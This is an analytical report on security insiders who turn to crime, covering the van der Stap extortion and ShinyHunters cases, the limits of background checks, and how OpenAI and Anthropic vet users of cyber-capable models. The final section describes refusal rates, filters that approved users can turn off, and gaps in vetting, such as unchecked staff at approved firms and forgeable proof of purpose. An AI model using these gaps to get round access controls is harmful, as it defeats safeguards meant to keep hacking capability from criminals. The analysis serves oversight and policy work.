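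DIVD blocked his account when it learned of his arrest and investigated whether he had misused its knowledge or resources. It found "no concrete evidence" that he had, according to a statement reproduced in *Nl: Three arrested in massive hacking, data theft and blackmail probe* (Dissent, 2023). The inquiry was internal, and the police had not asked DIVD for any data. Still, he had apparently been breaking into companies without DIVD's help for more than a year before he joined.

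Gore-Langton (2026), in *Amsterdam man arrested over links to ShinyHunters hacking group*, writes that the court found the defendant had leaked data stolen from "clients and other companies". If these were Hadrian's clients, he betrayed people who had trusted his employer, much as Martino did. But Gore-Langton doesn't say whose clients they were, and other reports of the verdict describe the victims only as companies he hacked.

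More than 100 people volunteered for DIVD, and all of them had endorsed its code of conduct. Honest volunteers can learn the limits from such a code, and it gives the organisation grounds to expel someone, but a dishonest applicant can sign it too. DIVD's crisis manager called van der Stap a "nice colleague" who had given no sign of breaking the rules.

### What the court found in 2023

The investigation began in March 2021, after a large Dutch company reported a data theft and threats. Police arrested van der Stap and two other young men on 23 January 2023. They said at the time that thousands of companies and institutions had probably been hacked, and that criminals had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of people. The case that reached court was smaller, with formal complaints from at least 12 companies, according to DutchNews.nl's *Hacker jailed for three years for blackmailing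 companies* (2023), although prosecutors thought the real number of victims was much higher.

The court convicted van der Stap of hacking, extortion, stealing and receiving data, and habitual money laundering, as PONT Data&Privacy's *Dutch hacker gets four years for data theft* (2023) reports. Crimesite's *ShinyHunters-leider Pepijn van der S. (24) ook verdacht* (2026) adds details of two victims that it doesn't name, a care provider and a company that paid him every month. The reports mention these payments:

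| Victim | What he did or threatened | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| RDC, which supplies software to garages | Threatened to spread stolen data | About €100,000 |
| Homefun, a jobs platform | Promised to destroy stolen data in return for payment | One bitcoin, then about €60,000 |
| Care provider | Encrypted patients' data with ransomware | $12,000 |
| Company extorted for almost two years | Threatened to publish customers' data | $5,000 a month; more than €250,000 in total |
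| Another company | Threatened to sell stolen data | Almost €750,000 |

Two years at $5,000 a month comes to only $120,000, which is hard to reconcile with the total. The company may have made other payments, or the total may include a rise in the value of the cryptocurrency. Taken at face value, the figures show that the five victims paid roughly €1.2 million. Van der Stap admitted laundering more than €1.5 million, and police found another €46,510 in cash at his home. Some of the difference may have come from selling data or from other victims.

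Paying him did not reliably protect a victim. RDC went to the police after he tried to sell its data a second time, and he did not destroy Homefun's data as he had promised. While awaiting trial, he told an interviewer that, as far as he knew, he had never leaked data that a victim had paid him to keep private. He may have been distinguishing between publishing data and selling it, but selling people's details also exposes them.

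His extortion methods were fairly crude. In the same interview, *Today's interview with Umbreon is brought to you by the letter "R"* (Dissent, 2023), he said he used a template for his threats, changing the victim's name and adding a sample of the stolen data. He might warn a European company that its fine for breaking privacy law could exceed the ransom. He had looked up a company's finances "maybe once or twice" to decide how much to demand, and otherwise usually made up a number. He had no informant like Martino but still collected large sums.

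Prosecutors asked for six years in prison. The court gave him four, one of them suspended, and ordered him to pay almost €300,000 in damages. It took into account that he was 21, had cooperated with investigators and had largely confessed, as well as his personal circumstances.

### Remorse, release and a return to security work

Van der Stap had chosen to stay in custody before his trial to continue therapy. He told Dissent that he felt guilty about all the victims, and that police files describing their panic attacks, lost jobs and sleepless nights had affected him deeply. He also said he had started to understand what victims go through when he saw incident response at DIVD. If so, he knew something of the harm while he was still attacking companies, since the case covered the period up to the month of his arrest.

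Dissent asked why anyone should believe Van der Stap, because he had said much the same twice before. When he was about 12, police had spoken to him about how an attack had affected a man's business. In 2019 he took part in Hack_Right, a Dutch programme for young hackers who have broken the law, and wrote a victim a letter of apology. Van der Stap conceded that people would find it hard to believe him and said he would have to prove himself over a long time. He had offered to let the authorities log all his internet activity, but prosecutors told him this wasn't practical.

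He also promised, "I won't work in cyber security again," saying it would be inappropriate after he had broken the sector's trust.

The Amsterdam security firm Neo Security hired him after his release, which Krebs dates to December 2025 and other reports to early 2026. The later date fits his sentence slightly better, because three years from his arrest ended on 23 January 2026. By September he was the firm's chief technology officer and offensive security lead, according to Claims Journal's *Cyber Worker Allegedly Moonlighted as ShinyHunters Hacker* (2026). Offensive security includes penetration testing.

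Taking the job broke his promise but did not necessarily show bad faith. As a condition of his suspended sentence, the court required him to try to find and keep paid work and to arrange to pay his debts. The reported conditions did not ban security jobs, and a young man with a criminal record and large debts might have found it hard to earn as much in another field.

Neo Security knew about van der Stap's conviction, which newspapers had covered widely, when it hired him. Its chief executive, Benjamin Korper, said he had wanted to give him a second chance. KSL's *Dutch 'reformed hacker' arrested in ShinyHunters investigation, police and boss say* reports that Korper told Reuters he had vetted van der Stap carefully. The article doesn't explain what the vetting involved or whether the firm limited or monitored his work afterwards. Given his known history of secret attacks, he could have worked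 under closer supervision than other staff, but he was in charge of the firm's offensive security work.

On 9 September 2026 van der Stap told Krebs that he was trying to turn his life around and make amends to his victims. He said he was still dealing with their lawsuits and claims for restitution. Police arrested him on 15 September.

### The ShinyHunters investigation

The police raided his home on the evening of 15 September. According to Krebs, they used flash-bang grenades to stun him while he was still logged in to his accounts. His messages later contributed to the suspicions about the negotiator Edward Dubrovsky.

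On 29 September a court extended his detention by 90 days, which would keep him in custody until late December. The police announcement did not name him, but Korper confirmed his identity. Police said they suspected him of "playing a role" in ShinyHunters (Corder, 2026, *Dutch police arrest a suspected ShinyHunters member; court orders 90-day detention*). Crimesite's headline calls him the group's leader, but its article says only that police suspect him of taking part in a criminal organisation. Claims Journal cites unnamed people who said the authorities had charged him over several ShinyHunters extortions and hacks. None of these accounts specifies which attacks he allegedly carried out or what he did in them.

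ShinyHunters denied any connection with Pepijn van der Stap. "Frankly, we are laughing," the group said in a statement quoted by GeenStijl's *Nederlandse hacker Pepijn van der Stap (24) opgepakt voor betrokkenheid bij ShinyHunters* (2026). The denial is weak evidence, because a criminal group could want to protect a member or discourage him from cooperating with the police.

A clue that might link van der Stap to ShinyHunters is also weak. When the group defaced the FBI's recruitment site, it left a picture of Umbreon, the Pokémon character whose name he had used. But the picture appears identical to one the group had used in a 2020 attack, so it may have been reused and had nothing to do with him.

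It is unclear whether investigators connect him with the FBI breach. Claims Journal places his arrest before the breach. That is hard to reconcile with the claim by Krebs's source that van der Stap's chats showed Dubrovsky already knew about the stolen FBI data. The theft may have begun before the group announced it, or messages may have kept arriving after the police took control of his account, but the published reports don't establish which.

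Korper learned of the arrest when the police called him late in the evening and asked to meet at the office. About eight officers searched it for hours and took servers. He said he was shocked, and that "absolutely everybody" he had spoken to was "flabbergasted". He hired an outside firm to check whether van der Stap had hacked Neo Security or its customers. By the end of September, the outside firm had found no evidence that he had.

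That finding is good news for the customers, but it is little help in judging the ShinyHunters suspicions. The group's known victims are mostly large organisations with no reported link to Neo Security. If van der Stap did help to attack them, he could have used his own computer without touching his employer's network. The review would also find nothing if he is innocent. In the earlier case, DIVD's inquiry found almost nothing wrong even though its volunteer had been extorting companies.

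### Why permission matters more than technique

Van der Stap used the same skills in his jobs and his crimes. Dutch law distinguishes the two by permission, defining the basic hacking offence, *computervredebreuk*, as intentionally and unlawfully entering a computer system. The term resembles the Dutch word for trespassing in someone's home.

Suppose a hotel chain hires a tester to attack its booking website. The tester guesses an employee's password, logs in, and copies five customer records as proof. This is lawful if the contract allows those methods. A stranger who did the same thing would be committing a crime, even though the website's logs might look identical.

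The contract protects the tester only within its limits. These are some of the ways a tester in the example could go beyond them:

- The tester finds a connection to the chain's payroll system, which the contract doesn't mention, and breaks into that as well.
- The tester logs in again in April with the same password, after the test has ended.
- The tester keeps the customer records and sells them.
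- The website runs on another company's servers, and the tester attacks those servers without that company's agreement.

In the last case the tester may have acted honestly, because the client might have wrongly claimed the right to approve the test. A physical test can raise the same problem. If the chain rents its offices, its managers may not be entitled to let a tester break in at night through the landlord's door. A guard or police officer who finds the tester there will see what looks like a burglary. A signed letter will help only if the signer had the authority to approve the test and somebody answers the phone to confirm it.

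Intent matters as well as permission. A tester who reasonably believed the client controlled the system has a much better defence than one who knew nobody had agreed to the test. But police may have to decide within minutes whether to make an arrest, and a court may take months to decide what the tester believed, so it is safest to settle who owns each system before the test begins.

DIVD's work is harder to classify because its volunteers look for weaknesses in systems whose owners haven't hired them. This is defensible if they do only what is needed to confirm a flaw and then warn the owner. The US Justice Department's 2022 policy protects good-faith research on similar grounds.

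Van der Stap told Dissent that he had abandoned some attacks and, in some of those cases, written anonymously to the victims to explain what he had found and how to fix it. The advice may have been useful, and it is some evidence of good faith, though by his own account he usually found hacking exciting at the time. It did not make the break-ins lawful, because he had already entered the systems without giving the owners a chance to refuse or set limits.

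The tools a person owns are also ambiguous evidence. After van der Stap's first arrest, police searched his computer and found copies of bank websites and text for phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or other information. A tester hired to see whether a bank's staff would fall for a fake message might legitimately have both. Police also found files of stolen logins and personal details, which would be much harder to explain.

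To tell an authorised test from an attack, an investigator needs records from outside the computer, such as a contract, a client's emails or an invoice. A security firm can make this easier by keeping a register of every authorised test that lists the client, systems, dates and testers. It can then compare the register with attack traffic leaving its network and ask about anything that doesn't match. The register wouldn't reveal an attack launched from an employee's home, but it would help a firm in Neo Security's position, because investigators who seize a testing company's servers are likely to find attack tools and clients' data on them whether or not anyone there has committed a crime.

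## How common such crime is, and what background checks can detect

Nobody knows what share of security professionals commit crimes. Court records show whom investigators caught, but calculating that share would also require an estimate of how many offenders they missed and a count of all security professionals.

Even the number of convictions is uncertain. Goldberg, Martin, Martino, Singla, Williams, Sharp, Liles and van der Stap make eight convicted people in three countries, but there may be others whose cases attracted less attention. The U.S. Department of Justice says its computer crime section has secured the convictions of more than 180 cyber and intellectual property criminals since 2020, but does not say how many worked in security. CyberScoop calls the BlackCat insiders' case rare, which is probably right, but it gives no figure either.

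Employers also keep many insiders out of court. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey of members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of fraud by people against the organisations they worked for, which examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The victims referred only 54% of cases to law enforcement, compared with 69% in the 2008 edition. Of those that made no referral, about half thought internal discipline was enough and 35% feared bad publicity. Since 72% of referrals led to a conviction, only about 39% of all cases ended in one, even though the examiners were reasonably sure who was responsible. Security firms may be even more reluctant to go to the police, because they depend on clients' trust.

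The ACFE study doesn't show how common such crime is, because each examiner described only the largest case they had investigated and nobody counted the honest employees. Only 4% of the offenders worked in IT departments, and the study excludes attacks on strangers, such as Goldberg's.

### Suspicion and self-report

The security company Malwarebytes paid for a more direct attempt to measure the problem. Osterman Research's *White Hat, Black Hat and the Emergence of the Gray Hat* (2018) reports a survey of 900 people who worked on cybersecurity in organisations with 200 to 10,000 employees. Two hundred respondents were in the United States, and 175 each were in the UK, Germany, Australia and Singapore. The survey used "gray hat" for someone who keeps a security job while committing cybercrime on the side. On average, respondents believed that 4.6% of their security colleagues were gray hats,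 while the average among UK respondents was 7.9%.

These figures measure suspicion, which can overstate or understate the true rate. One rumour can make a whole department suspect the same innocent person, while van der Stap's fellow volunteers at DIVD apparently noticed nothing. Malwarebytes (2018) nonetheless announced a "consensus estimate" that more than 5% of the world's security professionals were gray hats. It rounded 4.6% up and presented people's guesses about their colleagues as an estimate for the whole profession.

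Osterman Research also used the guesses to calculate costs. It assumed one insider breach a year, costing $8.7 million, and multiplied that by the percentage of suspected gray hats. At 4.6%, the result is about $400,000, roughly a third of the yearly security costs it estimated for a company with 2,500 employees. This is a poor measure of risk because the share of staff whom colleagues suspect isn't the probability of a breach.

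When asked about themselves, 12.2% of the survey's respondents said they had considered taking part in "black hat", or criminal, hacking, and 21.7% said they had been approached about it. These figures don't measure how many respondents had committed such crimes. The published results don't include that number, which would be the most useful self-reported figure here.

Another 41.4% said they knew or had known someone who took part in criminal hacking. That person may not have worked in security, and many respondents could have been thinking of the same offender. After van der Stap's arrest, for example, every DIVD volunteer who knew him could have answered yes to such a question.

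The 41% is weak evidence of the true rate, as a rough calculation shows. If one professional in 1,000 offends and their acquaintances all find out, someone who has known 530 other professionals has about a 41% chance of having known an offender. If 4.6% of professionals offend, someone who has known 11 or 12 others has about the same chance. Both numbers of acquaintances are plausible, depending on how well one has to know a person to count them, so the 41% is compatible with rates that differ by a factor of 46.

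Some of the answers also look careless or incomplete. In the UK, 8.6% said their organisation had hired a black hat hacker as a consultant, but 9.7% said it had used one for more than one project. In Germany, the percentages agreeing with the six statements in this part of the survey add up to less than 74%. At least a quarter of respondents there must therefore have agreed with none of them, yet nobody chose "none of the above". They may have skipped the question, and they may have included some people with something to hide.

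### Advertisements for criminal work

The Chartered Institute of Information Security (CIISec), a British professional body, had a former police officer and covert operative read job advertisements on dark web forums from June to December 2023 to find offenders offering their services. Digitalisation World's *Increase salaries or risk losing workers to cybercrime* reports that some advertisers claimed more than ten years' experience in security or IT, and that professional penetration testers offered to test criminals' products. Others were beginners looking for work or training. A smaller group came from outside the industry, including an unemployed voice actor who offered to help with phishing.

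The investigator, who used the name Mark, said it was relatively easy to tell moonlighting professionals from career criminals. The professionals' advertisements might mention a legitimate job or read like a LinkedIn post, according to Computer Weekly's *Cash-strapped cyber pros go rogue on the dark web*. But a career criminal could invent a respectable job to impress customers, and an undercover police officer might write a similar advertisement. Neither account says that Mark confirmed anyone's employment or that any of the advertisers found criminal work, and neither gives the number of advertisements he read.

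Digitalisation World's article on the research says that up to 10% of the cybersecurity workforce might leave the profession, but its introduction warns that the industry could lose them "to cybercrime". Most of them would presumably take another lawful job or retire.

In a newer study, the security company Kaspersky analysed 2,225 job-related posts on dark web forums from January 2023 to June 2025, or about 74 a month, according to Khaleej Times' *AI layoffs drive technology workers to dark web jobs*. One person can write many posts, though, and the total doesn't show how many of the writers had security jobs. The article reports that offers often arrived within 48 hours and without an HR interview, so someone with a sudden need for money could find criminal work faster than most lawful jobs.

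### Money and other motives

Some of the advertisers Mark found said they needed a "second job", and one wrote that "Xmas is coming and my kids need new toys". CIISec used the findings to argue for better pay and conditions. Low pay may well push some people towards crime, but almost 80% of the 302 security professionals in the institute's own 2022/23 survey rated their career prospects as good or excellent, according to Data Centre Solutions' *Cyber security professionals say industry is "booming"*. The advertisements could still have come from a small, unhappy minority.

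Respondents to the Malwarebytes survey also thought money was the main attraction. When Osterman Research asked why someone would become a black hat, 62.5% chose higher earnings, 50.4% the challenge and 39.7% revenge on an employer. Yet 53% agreed that fighting cybercrime pays better than committing it, so at least 15% gave both answers. They may have thought that criminals overestimate their earnings. Or they may have been thinking of gray hats, who keep their salaries and so can gain from crime even if it pays less than their jobs.

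A financial motive fits the convicted insiders fairly well, but they weren't all poor. Goldberg had debts, but Williams was highly paid. Van der Stap also found hacking exciting.

The fraud examiners in the ACFE study reported that 39% of offenders were living beyond their means and 29% had financial difficulties. Almost half had trouble at work before or during the fraud, such as a poor performance review or fear of losing their job. The study has no comparison group, so employers can't tell from it how well these signs predict fraud. Many honest employees also have debts and bad reviews. An examiner who already knows that someone is guilty may also find an expensive car more suspicious than it seemed at the time.

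### How long the offenders went undetected

The delays below run from the earliest known offence until investigators searched, confronted, arrested or charged the person. "None reported" means that accounts of the case mention no earlier conviction, not that the person passed a records check.

| Person and legal status | Earlier record | Earliest known offence | Who identified the person | Delay |
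|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg and Martin, convicted | None reported | May 2023 | FBI | About 25 months |
| Martino, convicted | None reported | April 2023, possibly 2022 | FBI | At least 24 months |
| Singla, convicted | None reported | September 2018 | Not reported | Up to 32 months |
| Williams, convicted | None reported | April 2022 | FBI | 40 months |
| Sharp, convicted | None reported | December 2020 | FBI | 3 months |
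| Liles, convicted | None reported | February 2018 | Police | Not reported |
| Van der Stap, convicted in 2023 | Programme for young offenders, 2019 | August 2020 | Police, after a victim's complaint | 29 months |
| Van der Stap, arrested in 2026 and not tried | Conviction in 2023 | Not public | Police | Unknown |
| Dubrovsky, charged | None reported | Not public | FBI | Unknown |
| Pinhasi, charged | None reported | December 2016 (alleged) | Researchers, then journalists and prosecutors | Almost 10 years |
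| Palacio, charged | None reported | 2024 (alleged) | A client's new adviser, then the FBI | About 2 years |
| CrowdStrike employee, no reported charges | Unknown | Unknown | Employer | Unknown |

The median delay is about 25 months for the seven convicted people whose delay is known. The median fraud in the ACFE study went undetected for 12 months, or 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees and 23 for those by owners and executives. The comparison is rough, partly because the ACFE figure stops at detection, while the table's delays continue until investigators acted against someone. Ubiquiti, for example, discovered its breach before investigators identified Sharp.

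The delays also don't show how long the crimes continued. The BlackCat insiders' known attacks had ended by the end of 2023, so an employer that began monitoring these employees in 2024 might have found nothing.

In the ACFE study, 43% of frauds were discovered through tips, and more than half of those tips came from employees. No known report on the people in the table attributes their discovery to a colleague's tip. Most of these people did at least part of their criminal work on private accounts or computers, where colleagues were unlikely to see it.

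However, the table probably makes employers look worse at catching insiders than they are. Most of the cases became public through prosecution, so the table leaves out employees whose firms caught them early and dismissed them quietly. CrowdStrike's dismissal of its employee might have remained private too if hackers hadn't posted his screenshots.

### What DigitalMint's checks could have found

DigitalMint has said it ran background checks, but in its statement to CyberScoop it didn't explain what they covered. Before hiring the offenders in the ACFE study, employers checked employment history for 52% of them, criminal records for 50%, references for about a third and credit for a fifth.

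An employment check on Martino would have confirmed real experience at established firms. Former colleagues giving references could have described only what they had seen. A criminal records check would probably have found nothing, since no account of the case mentions an earlier conviction.

Martino was reportedly already committing crimes when DigitalMint hired him in 2022. These may be the ransomware attacks that his plea documents date to around that year. If so, the company hired an active criminal whose crimes were not yet in any database it could search. His secret work for BlackCat began later, so no hiring check could have found it.

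Dishonest staff often pass background checks. The ACFE study found that employers had run checks on 64% of offenders before hiring them, and 88% of those checks revealed no warning sign. Only 4% of offenders had an earlier fraud conviction, and another 6% had been charged but not convicted.

The study includes only people who got the job, so the 88% figure isn't the share of dishonest applicants that background checks miss. If an employer rejected an applicant over a fraud conviction, that person never had a chance to defraud it and doesn't appear in the figures. Some dishonest people may also avoid employers that run thorough checks. The study therefore can't measure how many frauds the checks prevented.

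In the other 12% of checks, the employer found a warning sign and hired the person anyway. Something similar may have happened at Opexus, a US government contractor that employed twin brothers as engineers. According to FEDagent's *Contractor's Background Checks Under Scrutiny after Massive Breach Traced to Twin Brothers*, both had served prison sentences for hacking the State Department and a cosmetics company. Opexus and the security firm Mandiant later traced a major breach of federal data to them. A criminal records check should have revealed the convictions, so either nobody looked properly or Opexus hired them despite the result.

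Employers can have good reasons to hire people with a record, because some former hackers have reformed and their experience is useful. In the Malwarebytes survey, 11.3% of respondents said their organisation had hired a black hat hacker as a consultant. Neo Security wanted to give van der Stap a second chance. An employer that makes this choice already knows about the risk, so it has to protect itself mainly by limiting and supervising the work.

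Background checks can also miss people whose employers dismissed them quietly. Mason Wilder, ACFE's research director, argues in Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening* (2026) that when employers don't report fraudsters, the next employer finds no record of what they did. The applicant can present the dismissal as an ordinary change of job. A reference might reveal the dismissal, but only if the former employer is willing to explain why the person left.

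### Why most people a check flags may be innocent

Even a much better check would struggle if offenders are rare. Imagine that employers check 100,000 security staff, of whom 10 are offenders. The check catches half of the offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The results are

10 × 0.5 = 5 offenders, and 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 innocent people.

The employers now have a list of about 1,005 people. About 199 of every 200 people on it are innocent, even though the check wrongly flags only one innocent person in 100.

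The numbers are made up, but the same calculation works for any others. Let *p* be the share of staff who are offenders, *s* the share of offenders the check catches, and *f* the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. The share of flagged people who are offenders is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows. The table keeps the same check and changes only the number of offenders.

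| Offenders among 100,000 staff | Offenders flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | About 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 999 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 990 | 34% |
| 4,600 | 2,300 | 954 | 71% |

The last row uses the 4.6% from the Malwarebytes survey. If respondents' suspicions were accurate, employers would have good reason to investigate everyone the check flagged. In the first row, nearly everyone they investigated would be innocent.

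The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) warned that officials screening US government employees for security risks might have to "stall or sacrifice the careers" of many loyal employees to improve the chance of catching one threat. The alternative was to spend heavily on investigating everyone who tested positive.

In the first row, a flagged person is still 50 times as likely to be an offender as an average member of staff. If investigators examined all 1,005 flagged people, correctly identified four of the five offenders and wrongly accused 1% of the others, they would narrow the list to four offenders and ten innocent people. At ten hours per person, this would take about 10,000 hours, or 2,500 for each offender found. The investigators would also need new evidence, because rereading the same records would repeat the first check's mistakes.

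The check in the example also clears five offenders along with 98,990 innocent people. The risk that a person is an offender falls from 1 in 10,000 before the check to about 1 in 19,800 among those who pass. An employer could lose this benefit if it supervises people less closely because they have passed.

The assumption that a check at hiring would catch half of the offenders is also optimistic. If the ten offenders resembled those in the ACFE study, even a perfect search of criminal records would find only about one with an earlier fraud charge or conviction. Some of the others would have committed undiscovered crimes, and some would not yet have done anything wrong.

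### What repeated checks can add

About nine in ten offenders in the ACFE study had worked for their employer for at least a year when they committed the fraud, and 21% had been there for more than ten years. Their employers were relying on increasingly old background checks. Repeating a check can reveal a new arrest, a court judgment for debt or an outside business the employee didn't disclose.

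Changes in wealth are harder to interpret. An employer that looked at property records in the spring of 2024 might have asked how Martino could afford his new house, about a year before the FBI searched his home. By then his clients had paid their ransoms, and he could have attributed the money to savings, a loan or a cryptocurrency investment. Williams's luxuries would have raised fewer questions because his salary was high. Goldberg's debt might have appeared on a credit report, but so would the debts of many honest colleagues.

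Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If the check in the example wrongly flags a new random 1% of innocent staff every year, it will flag about 4,900 of them at least once in five years. If the errors come from something permanent, such as sharing a name with a criminal, it will flag roughly the same 1,000 people each time. Those people would have to keep clearing their names, so employers should record why they dismissed each alarm.

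A yearly check can easily miss a crime that lasts only a few months, such as Sharp's extortion attempt or Martino's betrayal of his clients. Monthly checks would shorten the gap but would still miss any crime that nobody has reported or recorded.

Kaspersky recommends that employers search dark web forums for former employees' CVs and train recruiters to notice "shadow experience" in applications, according to the Khaleej Times. These measures could catch someone who advertises carelessly, but are less likely to catch a person who uses a false name, as Williams did.

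Employers could also make better use of what they already know. Among the ACFE offenders with earlier discipline for fraud-related conduct, 65% had been disciplined by the organisation they were now caught defrauding, and some of these had been disciplined elsewhere too. Those employers could have found the records without an outside database, and could have moved the person to a job with less access or had someone else review the work.

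## How AI developers approve users of their cyber models

AI developers now vet security professionals too. Their most capable models can find and exploit software flaws, so the developers restrict some kinds of hacking work and relax the limits for approved customers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed rules for this.

### Why developers restrict some requests

A defender and an attacker may type the same request. One example in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) is a request for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's cookies. A penetration tester could use the tool to show a client what malware on an employee's laptop might steal, while a criminal could use it to get into the employee's accounts without a password. ShinyHunters said the CrowdStrike insider had supplied login cookies of this kind.

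OpenAI uses filters to block some requests for hacking help and trains its models to refuse them. In August 2026, the company tested how often its models completed requests for advanced hacking help, such as getting past a login or linking several exploits together. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% for users with the lower level of approval, which turned off the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

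The lower level of approval therefore made almost no difference to these requests. It helps more with routine defensive work, such as analysing malware, which the filters can also block. The test measured only whether a model complied, not whether its answer worked. In OpenAI's tests of skill, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits in one test, but the general model did better in a harder one under the standard limit on the number of steps.

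A model that doesn't refuse their requests could still be worth a lot to a dishonest researcher. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, and reported them to Google. It also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker extra control. Turning a flaw into a working exploit takes further work, but Peter Williams sold a single exploit for $2 million.

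### The two programmes

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is now called Daybreak. It has two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced testing and research. Every Red organisation can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but the newer GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November 2026, needs separate approval. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI would at first offer GPT-6 Cyber to only a few customers because of concerns about misuse.

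In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to a few selected organisations through a scheme called Project Glasswing (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Since October, its Cyber Verification Program has offered newer Mythos models in three tiers. Individuals, including independent researchers, can apply for the lowest tier, although the models refuse more requests in the lower tiers.

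The table compares the published rules as of early December 2026, mainly from the help pages of OpenAI and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | OpenAI: Daybreak | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals (Blue only); organisations (Blue or Red) | Individuals (Defense Access only); organisations (any tier) |
| Proof of identity | Government ID for individuals; business verification for organisations | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; organisations add legal name, address and registration number |
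| Proof of purpose | Description of the planned work; list of accepted evidence not disclosed | Description of the work; Red Team Access also needs proof such as an accreditation |
| Does approval cover the whole company? | No; an owner turns it on for approved users, groups or projects | Yes on Team plans; elsewhere an administrator assigns it |
| Does the developer approve each user? | Terms refer to "specific end user IDs" | No list of names in the published requirements |
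| Maximum number of users | Not disclosed | No default limit for Defense; 75 for Red Team; 25 for Specialized |
| Background checks on staff | Not disclosed | Organisation attests to them for Red Team and Specialized |
| Extra capability | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models. Red: fewer refusals on the newest models, plus specialised cyber models | Defense: incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws. Red Team: penetration testing, exploit development. Specialized: testing critical infrastructure |
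| Still forbidden | Unauthorised access, stealing passwords or data, helping sanctioned entities | Extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference |
| Data kept | Zero retention only by separate arrangement; length of retention not disclosed | Retention required, with some exemptions; length not disclosed |
| Withdrawal | OpenAI can suspend or end access at its discretion, without refund | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies |

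### What applicants have to prove

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and register a hardware security key, a small device that confirms who is logging in. The applicant can then start an identity check run by the company Persona. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. The identity check links the account to a real person, and the key makes it harder for anyone else to use the account.

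In a notice to users, OpenAI says it fixed a technical issue in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and asked their owners to apply again. The notice does not include the number of accounts or indicate whether anyone was wrongly approved.

A company applies to OpenAI through an administrator, who describes the organisation and the work it wants to do. Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then checks whether the company is eligible and suitable. OpenAI doesn't publish a list of sufficient credentials, and its support staff won't explain the checks behind a failed verification. This must frustrate honest applicants, but it makes the system harder to game.

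Anthropic's requirements for Red Team Access are more specific. A penetration testing firm needs one of these in its own name:

- a testing accreditation, such as one from the industry body CREST
- full membership of FIRST, an association of incident response teams
- a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws
- authority to assign CVE numbers to new flaws.

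A smaller firm without any of these must have a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, and at least two testers with offensive security certifications. It must also supply a client reference or a redacted document from a job in the past year. Anthropic says meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval, and it prefers evidence it can check independently. A front company such as FIN7's Bastion Secure would probably struggle to find two certified testers willing to be named as its staff, but it could forge a redacted test report.

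Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. This tier covers tests of systems such as power grids and the networks that transfer money between banks. Applicants must show that they have authority to test these systems and explain which tasks they can't do with Red Team Access.

A legitimate company with real customers can still be refused access. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that Anthropic considers whether someone might divert the model's capabilities or compel an organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they may pass the capabilities on. Trenchant, which made hacking tools for governments, would presumably face this extra caution. However, the stated reason concerns the customers, and Williams was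 an employee who sold to a buyer Trenchant had not approved.

### Which employees receive access

When a developer approves a company, people the developer has never checked may gain access. On Anthropic's Team plan, a subscription for smaller organisations, approval automatically turns on Defense Access for every user, and the customer can't limit it to security staff.

Companies on Anthropic's larger plans can be more selective about who gets access. An administrator gives access to a role or a workspace, which is a separate area within the company's account. Anthropic advises administrators not to give access to people who don't do security work. For Red Team Access, the company may add only members of the team described in its application. But under the published requirements, an in-house team gives its name, its leader and its "approximate headcount", not the name of every member. Administrators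 can add more people from the team later without a new application.

The limit of 75 users gives some protection against casual sharing. Every administrator counts towards it, and a company that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it removes someone. Anthropic can presumably see each user's account, but that doesn't prove it has checked the user's identity or history. Anthropic leaves background checks to the employer, which must attest that it does them. The requirements don't specify what the checks must cover or how often the employer must repeat them.

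OpenAI comes closer to approving individual users. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, as worded in August 2026, limits access to a company's approved account, its API keys (each works like a password that lets software send requests to a model) and the user IDs that OpenAI has approved. The company may give access only to its own personnel who need it, and is responsible for everything they do with it.

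A user ID identifies an account, and several people or programs may use the same API key. According to OpenAI's help page, business customers may go through an organisation-level check instead of individual identity verification. An incident responder at an approved firm may therefore be able to use Daybreak without showing OpenAI any ID, while a freelance researcher has to show a government ID and buy a hardware key. The responder may also be able to use Red, which OpenAI does not normally offer to individuals.

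Administrators at approved companies make many of the final decisions about access. After OpenAI approves a company, access stays off until an owner turns it on. People who use OpenAI's coding tool Codex with a ChatGPT login must also turn it on themselves before making a request. These steps help prevent accidental use but give less protection against a dishonest owner, who can choose the users.

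### Work for clients

Most of the security firms in the earlier cases sold services to other organisations, which neither developer's basic approval covers. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* limits Daybreak to a company's internal security work and excludes "externally offered security services". Firms that want to use the models for clients can apply to a partner programme. OpenAI says that under its managed-service arrangement, the partner's trained staff operate the model and customers receive the results.

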